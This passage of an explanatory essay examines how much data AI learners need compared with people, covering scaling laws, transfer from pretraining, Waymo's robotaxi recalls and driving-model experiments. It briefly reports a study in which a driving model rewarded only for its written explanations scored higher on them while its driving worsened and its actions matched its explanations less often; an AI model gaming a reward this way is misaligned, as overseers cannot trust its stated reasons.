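These assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games with ten kinds of object. In an ideal case, where each observation rules out half of the remaining games, about 125 observations would identify the right one, since log₂(3.6 × 10^37) ≈ 125. EMPA initially assigns the same probability to every possible game, so its advantage comes from the assumptions that exclude all other games from the start.

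The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people and with DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program that starts without such knowledge. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, while DDQN was still exploring at random.

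This is strong evidence that the right assumptions can make learning thousands of times more efficient. But the test suited EMPA unusually well. The researchers wrote the games in the same descriptive language that EMPA uses for its guesses, and they gave EMPA the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. Its knowledge was also not enough by itself, because it failed many games when they replaced its method of exploring with random exploration or removed parts of its planner. Tsividis and colleagues leave open how people acquire such knowledge and whether a machine could learn it from experience alone.

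### Patel's objection

Patel accepts that a teenager has 16 years of physical intuition, but he says that Waymo and Tesla have still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. He doesn't show the calculation. At 30 miles an hour, 1,000 times the teenager's 93,000 hours is about 2.8 billion miles, and 10,000 times is 28 billion. Knoche reports that Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software switched on, which is within Patel's range if all those miles count as training data. Waymo's 500,000 hours are about five times the teenager's. Tesla's total probably overstates how much data the task needs, because most of those miles are ordinary driving that adds little.

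Patel makes a similar comparison for language, estimating that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a smaller gap for a much smaller model, which rose from chance to 74% on a grammar test after training on about 230 billion words. That is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child encounters by age 13. The paper offers the comparison only as an illustration, since a child also sees, touches and talks to people.

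One of the main disagreements is over how much the other senses add. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes deliver about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the waking hours of 12 years. That is about 15 times his figure for a large text corpus, and at his rate of four bits per token it equals 600 trillion tokens. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of at least several hundred, mostly because there is no agreed way to count visual information when each moment looks much like the last.

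Patel argues that sensory data can't be what makes people smart, since blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes a similar point about people who are blind from birth and people who are both deaf and blind. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence comes from the volume of sensory data, but it is weaker for driving, because someone who has never seen traffic lacks relevant experience.

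Evolution might also have supplied some of the knowledge. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the trained weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. But EMPA suggests that useful knowledge can take up little space. Its 14 effects of contact would fit on a page, and they saved it thousands of attempts. The genome could therefore still hold a short and powerful set of assumptions.

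Patel's best argument concerns new skills. Leading language models have already read far more than any person, so a lack of general reading can't explain why they need so much further training. He says that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. (Patel still expects AI companies to profit from automating common office tasks, because they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses.)

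Knoche would answer that a pretrained model can learn quickly in context, and can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. But in-context learning leaves the model's weights unchanged, and changing them usually takes many examples. A teenager's 20 hours of practice produce a lasting skill, so changing the weights is the fairer comparison. Companies that hire hundreds of experts may also be paying partly for expert reliability, which is a higher standard than a beginner's competence.

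### How much a larger network would help

Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss, so the brain might simply be a very large network. Patel gives it 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, against perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Treating a synapse as a weight is a guess, but the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives an idea of what the extra size could be worth:

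L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and E is the loss that neither can reduce. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product ND, and a 1% larger network has to train on about 1% less data. At the compute-optimal point, where the budget gives the lowest loss, the gain from a slightly larger network exactly cancels the cost of less data:

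a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b.

The network-size term A/N^a is therefore b/a, or 0.82, times the data term. If the data term is 1, the two add up to 1.82. Unlimited weights would remove the network-size term, so the data term could rise from 1 to 1.82 without changing the loss. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the saving in data would be

D_old / D_new = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

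Patel rounds this to about 10 and concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion weights would already achieve much of the saving, cutting the data needed by a factor of about 4.5.

Better estimates of the constants make little difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the original fit and estimated a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which lowers the saving to 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to another dataset with both exponents at 0.353, which also gives 7.1 times.

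But Patel goes too far when he says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. If both exponents equal b, the saving is 2^(1/b), or about 1,000 when b is 0.1. Zheng and colleagues measured a data exponent of 0.188 in their open-loop driving test. If the exponent for network size were the same, unlimited weights would save a factor of 40.

The calculation also assumes that driving systems start at the compute-optimal point, and they may be far from it. The network has to fit on a computer in the car, and Knoche estimates that the 16 gigabytes of memory in one of Tesla's computers could hold at most about 32 billion weights. Companies can partly make up for a small network by training it on more data. If they train it on 100 times the compute-optimal amount for its size, the network-size term is about three times the data term, and unlimited weights would cut the data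 needed by a factor of (1 + 3)^(1/0.28), or about 140. So small computers might explain a large part of the driving gap, if driving follows a law of this kind and companies train far past the compute-optimal point.

The law is also least reliable for a learner like the brain, which has very many connections and little data. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted the five training runs with the fewest tokens per weight poorly. Some of those runs had much higher losses than other runs with similar computing budgets.

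Better training methods can help in that situation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments with only 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a person's childhood. The researchers repeated the data, limited how closely the networks could fit it, made the networks larger and combined several of them. They estimate that, with unlimited computing, this approach would match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as standard continued training. These are large improvements, but still far short of the thousandfold gap Patel describes.

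### Could general experience replace the logs today?

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has a life's experience. But he says that no known general learning algorithm could drive as well as a person even if it spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then practiced in a car for 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

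Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for learning a model of the world that transfers to new tasks and improves with experience. He disagrees that such a system would have been the easy option, partly because it might be too large to run in a car. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with some known improvements and about two years of varied driving, could drive as well as a person.

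This doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the 30 hours he allows. Knoche's estimate supports the milder claim that existing methods could learn from much less driving than companies now use. But Byrnes's argument that no system has met his challenge isn't decisive either, because a company that wants a working taxi service soon has good reason to collect more logs and use a small network, even if a slower and more expensive method would need fewer logs. Engineers have also begun a limited version of the attempt by building driving models on general ones.

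### How pretraining replaces task data

Researchers have measured how much task data broad pretraining can replace, though mostly outside driving. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some networks only on code in the programming language Python. They pretrained others on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python. For each fine-tuned network, they worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that

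D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β,

where D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning and N is the number of weights. For pretraining on text, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. Then D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining on text therefore helps as much as about 475 times the Python the network received. The paper's graph shows about 1,000 for the same case, so the law gives only a rough estimate for a single network.

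This multiplier shrinks as task data grows. Increasing the Python data from 300,000 characters to 3 million raises D_T by only half, so the multiplier falls from 475 to about 72. Making the network ten times larger multiplies D_T by 2.4. Pretraining helps most when a learner has little practice, as the teenager does. But for the multiplier to match the 25,000-fold gap between 20 hours and Waymo's dataset, this network would have to train on only about 2,400 characters of Python, far fewer than the researchers tested.

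The pretraining text might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues added Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They expected this to double the effective data if stray Python explained the whole benefit. The effective data instead increased 4.5 times, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text.

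The law holds only when task data is scarce, which the researchers define as no more than a tenth of what a network would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With abundant Python, pretraining made the smallest networks worse, and they did not catch up with networks trained from scratch even when given 10 or 100 times the data needed for near-best performance. The researchers call this "ossification", because the weights seem to become too fixed to absorb new information. They did not explore whether other training settings would prevent it. A company with a large driving log and a small on-board network therefore can't assume that pretraining will help.

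Later tests support the general idea, but the constants vary between tasks. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the amount of pretraining data affected results most, followed by network size, while fine-tuning data had a modest effect. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted a law of the same form to models that read heart traces, and found exponents on fine-tuning data of 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for three tasks. An exponent above 1 means the multiplier grows with more task data, whereas for Python it shrank. The growth can't continue indefinitely, but the difference shows that the Python constants are no basis for estimating how many driving hours pretraining would replace.

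The pretraining also has to be suitable. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robots began to learn from videos of people only after sufficiently diverse pretraining. *UniWAM* (2026) suggests that human video hinders robot learning at small scale but may help at large scale.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, examined how much pretraining could help if it were unlimited. He fine-tuned a language model from 15 stages of its pretraining on five datasets and fitted the formula

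L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E,

where p is the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term disappears, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, remains. Only more fine-tuning data can then reduce the loss towards its floor, E.

G was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. With unlimited pretraining and f = 1,000, the formula puts the model about 0.11 above its floor on the mathematics and 1.10 above it on the biographies. The five values of G don't simply follow similarity to ordinary text, since Barnett also found a small gap for a cat's genome, probably because the model could find little structure there to learn. The biographies are still a useful case because pretraining could teach the model what a biography is like, but not the facts of a newly invented world. Tonight's road closures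 pose a similar problem for a pretrained car and for the teenager, who has to read the signs.

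## Driving: what robotaxis have needed beyond driving logs

Sceptics have long argued that a car needs common sense to drive safely among people, and that driving logs will not supply it. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so we can test this argument against their record. Their record also gives some idea of where companies have found the context that the logs lacked.

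### The common-sense argument

In a 2019 Aeon essay, republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can't walk* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that drivers have to decide at once what to do about things they see in the road. Most people would drive over a torn paper bag, swerve around broken glass, stop for a dog, and keep going towards a flock of pigeons because the birds will fly off. They might drive through a heap of snow but go round a snowman. Self-driving cars at the time could brake hard for things that no person would stop for, and their most common accident was a human driver hitting them from behind.

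Mitchell thought more training data or more rules probably wouldn't solve this. In her view, the cars lacked "core knowledge", much of which people never write down or even notice they have. By about five months, babies know that a hidden object still exists, and by 18 months they can recognise when someone needs help. She suspected that learners can't take a shortcut to this knowledge through an encyclopedia, training videos or a virtual world, because they have to grow up actively in the world. If she is right, broad pretraining won't fill the gap any better than driving logs.

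Gary Marcus, another critic of current AI, worries more about novelty. He thinks new cases will keep turning up however much data a company collects. In 2016 he gave the example of a parade. Someone who has seen few parades can still recognise that there are many people around and that it's best to wait, but a system that has memorised its training data might fail to match the crowd to anything. He repeated the argument in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* in 2023, after a driverless car got stuck in concrete.

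In the LessWrong post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, kraemahz (2022) asked whether driving on any road without supervision requires artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as versatile as a person. Kraemahz accepted that services like Waymo's can work in limited urban areas, but argued that elsewhere a car might meet sinkholes, landslides, and people who box it in, throw paint at its sensors or pose as road workers to rob it. One commenter replied that human drivers don't handle these situations especially well. Another pointed out that a car only has to make the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence could do.

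Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, rejects Mitchell's premise in *How do you teach a car that a snowman won’t walk*. He denies both that everyone shares this core knowledge and that a self-driving car needs it. A driver who trusts common sense and drives through a pile of leaves may hit the tree trunk underneath. A car could learn a different sense of danger, concerned only with road safety.

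Downes is right that a car doesn't need to know why snowmen stay where they are. It can go slowly round anything of that size and lose a few seconds. But caution is dangerous when the drivers behind don't expect it. Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 cars because they braked hard when they shouldn't have, and some of those stops led to collisions and injuries, according to a Chinese column, DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026). So a car can do without some common sense, but with delays and some risk of collisions, and Mitchell and Downes disagree partly about how serious those drawbacks are.

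### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In May the company was operating in 10 major cities and giving over half a million trips a week, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported. Two recalls in November each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. (These recalls mostly involve software updates or limits on where the cars may drive, and the cars don't go back to a workshop.)

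Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. After 170 million miles, it also said they were 13 times safer than people in crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in both figures. It also chooses the streets, weather and hours in which its cars drive, so a fair comparison has to match the human driving to those conditions. Waymo says its human benchmarks are statistically comparable, but the 95% is still the company's own estimate. Even if better matching cut the advantage from twentyfold to fivefold, Waymo's cars would still have 80% fewer serious crashes than people.

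Mitchell expected the lack of common sense to be the main obstacle to wide deployment, and Marcus objected in 2023 when California let Waymo and Cruise operate around the clock across San Francisco. Waymo has expanded a long way since then without anyone first solving common sense, which counts against the strongest predictions.

But crash statistics are a poor measure of missing context, because a car that misreads a scene usually doesn't crash. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents, with no collisions or injuries. At May's rate of half a million trips a week, the company would have given about 2.9 million trips in those 40 days, or roughly 260,000 for each incident. The incident rate per freeway trip must have been higher, since many trips don't use a freeway. Incidents like these led California to bar the cars from its freeways,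 though none of the 11 would appear in crash statistics.

### Maps, rules and people on call

Waymo gives its cars detailed maps, which help it offer a driverless service from a rider's first trip. A car uses its map alongside its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The map is particularly useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and it lets the onboard computer focus its processing on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A car can learn from driving logs in Phoenix how lanes generally work, but not how they run through a particular junction in Miami.

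Waymo relies on learning in some parts of its system and explicit knowledge in others. It has replaced many small networks with a few large ones, partly so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant in a scene. But a separate onboard system checks every path these networks generate against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This checker also uses machine learning, but Waymo didn't have to infer the traffic laws from its logs because legislators had already written them.

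When the software is unsure, it can send a question to a staff member. Marcus argued in 2023 that no car on public roads was truly self-driving, because each had a safety driver on board or somebody who could help remotely. This is a reasonable objection to the word "self-driving", but human help doesn't account for the safety record. Waymo describes the requests at dark traffic signals as occasional. The person who answers one judges what to do at that junction, and the software does the rest of the driving.

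Waymo can also avoid a problem by not driving where it arises. At various times it has withdrawn its cars from freeways, flood-prone roads and areas with severe weather.

Tesla's robotaxis should eventually show how much of this support a fleet needs, since Tesla relies on cameras and uses less mapping than Waymo. But in May 2026 the Los Angeles Times still described Tesla as trying to catch up, without Waymo's scale or reach. A smaller service has fewer chances to reveal rare failures, so its record is still weak evidence about whether detailed maps are necessary. The miles Tesla's customers have driven with its supervised software don't settle the question either, because a person sat behind the wheel, ready to supply whatever context the software lacked.

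### Dark signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo had already designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests came in at once that some answers were late. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

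This can happen quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the cars send five questions a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises this to 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait five minutes for an answer. Some of the waiting cars will also block others, which may then send more questions.

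The cars had the rule but no information that the power was out across the district. Waymo's main remedy was to give them information about regional outages, which was meant to let them cross dark junctions more decisively. They would then send fewer questions, and the ten people in the example could again answer them all.

More driving data could have helped with part of the problem. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and thousands of uneventful crossings are good evidence that cars can ask less often. But Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which a single car's log would barely capture. Clearing a street might therefore have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service,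 told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

### School buses

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. The cars had detected the buses and stopped or begun to stop, but then set off again too early.

Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The software included features to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

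A person who knows that the bus has stopped for children would not think its driver was trying to leave, so they would not face this conflict. In that sense the cars lacked background knowledge. But earlier software had the same features for giving way and had not behaved like this, so the immediate cause was an update that disrupted behavior that had worked. The DoNews column describes research from Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan on a similar "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a driving model in some scenarios and makes it worse in others.

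Waymo's fix made its cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. This amounts to a rule, but the filing doesn't specify whether engineers wrote it by hand or trained a network to follow it. By 17 November, all affected cars had the update and police had issued 12 citations for illegally passing school buses. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers do the same.

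The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November. That day, NHTSA's Tanya Topka wrote to ask whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka 2025). The total had reached 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson said the violations had continued after the December recall, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB, a federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry, which covers incidents on 12 and 14 January.

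In November 2026 NHTSA began a review of the remedy, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Later changes may have worked where that update failed. But citations cover only cases in which the police acted, and the Austin district had been finding violations with cameras on its buses.

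At least one of the January incidents may have had a different cause. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a secondhand account, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker wrongly cleared it to go. If so, more driving data or a better rule might not have helped, because the person Waymo relied on for context made the mistake.

Also in January, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Head Topics reports that the Waymo was going about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and that the girl had climbed out of a stopped car in a line of traffic. Mitchell's essay mentions a similar risk, a child chasing a ball into the road. NHTSA is examining whether the Waymo was cautious enough for the time and place. Its speed was low and a careful person might also have hit her, so this is a less clear case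 of missing knowledge than the school bus cases.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The system detected that the water might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026), and cameras in Austin recorded others driving onto a flooded street and stalling.

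In the 20 April case, the car's perception system identified the danger, but the software responded to possible deep water by slowing down instead of stopping. Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its filing, so it isn't clear whether the software underestimated what water can do to a car or overestimated the danger of stopping on a fast road. The car may also have lacked information that no camera could supply, since muddy water hides its depth and the state of the road beneath. People have the same difficulty, and some of them drive into floods, but a driver who can't judge the depth has good reason to stop.

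Waymo's first response, from the day of the accident, was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather information and changes to its maps. People at Waymo had decided which conditions were too dangerous, and the weather information indicated when and where those conditions were likely, so the cars learned nothing about water from the restriction. When the recall of 3,791 vehicles began, the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

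### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The DoNews column points out that these are different faults, even if the result looks the same. Failing to recognise a closure is a perception problem, while driving through the cones to avoid something else is an error in ranking risks.

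The roadworks in Phoenix were planned, so the cars could have managed without the signs if they had had a current list of closed ramps. Waymo's remedy in June included this kind of information, along with software that recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

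This remedy failed to prevent the 11 closed-lane incidents that began in October, three of which happened on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that California then barred Waymo from its freeways and that the company halted freeway driving across the US. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a better remedy than staying off freeways.

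Roadworks, floods and school buses are familiar to any experienced driver, so the endless supply of strange new events that Marcus describes doesn't explain these failures very well. The DoNews column assumes that such scenes appear in the cars' training. Waymo also has an unusual amount of experience to draw on. It tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles and uses an automated critic to look for bad driving in simulation and on the road. The column suggests that familiar features of a scene can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that training has not covered. These combinations are still a kind of long tail, but engineers may find them harder to search for because each part of the scene looks ordinary.

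Such failures also tend to come in groups. When one person overlooks a closed ramp, the next driver may still notice it. Cars that run the same software lack the same information, so several of them can fail at the same closure in a day. This makes a missing piece of context more disruptive in a large fleet than in one driver, and an average over millions of miles doesn't show the grouping.

### Police in the road

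A Waymo's response to a rolling roadblock in November 2026 gives Mitchell and Marcus better support. In this manoeuvre, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway with their lights on, to hold back traffic while others clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo tried to overtake, driving briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes meeting a rolling roadblock for the first time after he moved to California. He didn't know what it was, but it seemed obvious that an officer swerving with the lights on didn't want drivers to speed past, so he slowed down and stayed behind. He needed no examples because he already knew what police are for and how they get people to do things. More logs might teach a system the same response, since they would include other drivers holding back. But Hogan responded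 correctly the first time, which Marcus thinks these systems can't reliably do.

The other November recall concerned junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer from it. The software may have lost track of the officer, and so lacked what Mitchell's five-month-old babies know, that hidden objects still exist. Or it may have kept track of the officer and dropped only the instruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. It says that vision-language models help it reason about scenes such as an officer's hand signals. The car had already received the situational fact it needed, which was the officer's instruction, but it also needed the background knowledge that the instruction still applies when the officer is briefly out of sight.

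## Driving: tests of models with and without general knowledge

Waymo's safety record can't show how much its vision-language models help, because the same cars also have lidar, detailed maps and remote staff. A direct test of broad pretraining would compare two driving models that differ only in whether they had it. Most published comparisons either change something else as well or give both models the same pretraining and change how they use it.

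### From camera images to a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. In the main tests, the model receives images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's motion over the previous two seconds. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, which here are lists of numbers describing parts of the image. A 448 × 280-pixel image becomes a 16 × 10 grid of 160 tokens.

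The tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers to give it physical common sense. The model writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. At a construction site, for example, it wrote that the car was moving to the right to avoid the barriers.

A second network then plans the path, using the images, the past motion and the explanation. It starts with random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of numbers, each giving the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for a tenth of a second. If a is the current draft, o the observations and r the written reasoning, each step of refinement is

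a_new = a + δ · v(a, o, r),

where v is the direction of change that the network has learned and δ is the size of the step. Equations of motion convert the finished draft into positions on the road. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds on one graphics processor, and 70 of those go on writing the explanation.

Nvidia used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries for training and evaluation, then fine-tuned the model on 700,000 video segments with written explanations. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the explanations, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. To keep explanations from citing anything the driver could not yet have seen, the labellers looked for causes only in the first two seconds of a segment and used the next six to identify what the driver did. Nvidia says this method "distills world knowledge from large models". So although the videos are task-specific data,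 the explanations bring external context into training.

### With and without written reasoning

To test the explanations, Nvidia fine-tuned copies of one base model on the same segments. One copy learned to output only a path, another to name basic manoeuvres such as "steer left" before the path, and a third to write an explanation first. Each copy proposed six paths, and the error was the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. On difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres for the path-only copy, 0.928 for the one that named manoeuvres and 0.868 for the one that wrote explanations. The explanations cut the error by almost 13%, but naming manoeuvres without giving reasons cut it by about half as much. On ordinary scenes, with the route supplied, the explanations cut the error by 4.8%.

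Both copies in this comparison use the same base model, size and videos. They also share the same pretraining, so the comparison tests the effect of written reasoning, not broad pretraining. Nvidia tested whether Cosmos-Reason's extra training helped using LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes. Cosmos-Reason answered 66.2% correctly, compared with 62.2% for a general model of similar size. This is evidence that it understands the scenes better, but a model can correctly answer a question about a red light and still fail to brake.

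The paper also reports that, with the number of training steps fixed, increasing the driving data from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments cut a small model's path error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres. Increasing it to 2 million cut the error only to 0.874 metres. The model saw each segment fewer times in the larger sets, so longer training on them might have reduced the error further.

Nvidia ran its closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and redraws the camera view when the car leaves the recorded path. In 75 difficult 20-second scenes, the car left the road in 17% (about 13 scenes) without written reasoning and 11% (about 8) with it. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene, which Nvidia reports as a 25% reduction. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. Excluding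 close encounters that were not the car's fault, the average distance was 0.86 kilometres without reasoning and 0.87 with it, a difference much smaller than the margins of error. Written reasoning probably helped the car stay on the road, but these results are weak evidence that it prevented collisions.

In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) removed the explanations from a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, after training. The model passed 252 of 300 AlpaSim scenes with its explanations and 243 without them. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about nine scenes, so chance could explain it. At-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21 without the explanations, which is somewhat better evidence that the explanations helped.

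But the explanations also misled the model. In one scene, the text called for a lane change that the road did not allow, and the model planned it anyway. When Seo and Joa compared planned paths with recorded drives, the model did slightly better with no explanation than with its usual one, and better still when they halved the explanation's influence. They then trained a small controller to vary this influence at each refinement step, and the model passed 262 scenes. Because the model had already been trained on explanations and its weights stayed fixed during the test, removing the text at run time may understate how much it helped during training.

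Nvidia's experiments also show that a model can get better at explaining without getting better at driving. When the researchers rewarded a small version of Alpamayo only for good explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the model's path error grew slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and its actions matched its explanations less often. When the researchers also rewarded the model for matching its actions to its explanations, the error fell to 1.92 metres.

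### Answering questions about the scene

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, also worried that a model might say the light is red and then accelerate. They built a driving model on a small vision-language model with about 1 billion weights, and trained it to drive, describe its decisions and answer questions about the scene. They paired many of the scenes with several instructions, each with a different path, so that the model had to use the instruction as well as the image to predict the path.

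The model did well on the language tasks "while maintaining high driving performance" in CARLA, a driving simulator. Learning to answer questions left its driving about as good as before, which is evidence against the idea that any extra language training will improve driving. This doesn't show that broad pretraining is useless, because even without the question training, the model would still be built on pretrained vision and language networks.

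The questions may have added so little because of how Renz and colleagues made their data. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal state did all the driving, and the researchers also used rules to generate the questions and answers. A question about which car is ahead may teach the model little that it couldn't learn from examples of the program braking for that car. The program could also demonstrate only the knowledge of the world that people had put into its rules. CARLA's scenarios include jaywalkers, roadworks and cars with an open door, and a driver can handle many of these by tracking where things are and how they move.

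### A small model without language

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a much smaller model that has 68 million weights and uses only a front camera. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data. In KE:SAI's own tests in AlpaSim, it scored higher than both Nvidia's released version of Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

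This is strong evidence that a model can do well in AlpaSim without a general language model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in size, driving data and training method. Alpamayo's dataset is about 44 times as large as KE:SAI's. KE:SAI's training data also included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have prepared the model for how the simulator looks.

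Much of the work in KE:SAI went into preventing shortcuts. The model first learned to map the road and draw boxes around objects, then to plan with its current speed as an input, and only then to use points marked on the intended route. KE:SAI added the speed late to prevent the copycat problem, in which a model continues what it is already doing. It added the route points late to keep the model from following them off the road. KE:SAI also hid each of the three points 91% of the time, so all three were missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the examples.

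The maps and boxes are external context, since a record of steering and braking doesn't show which shapes are vehicles. But they contain much less general knowledge than web text. If avoiding shortcuts is enough to beat a much larger model with broad pretraining, AlpaSim's scenes may contain few cases where general knowledge changes the right action.

### Changing the vision encoder

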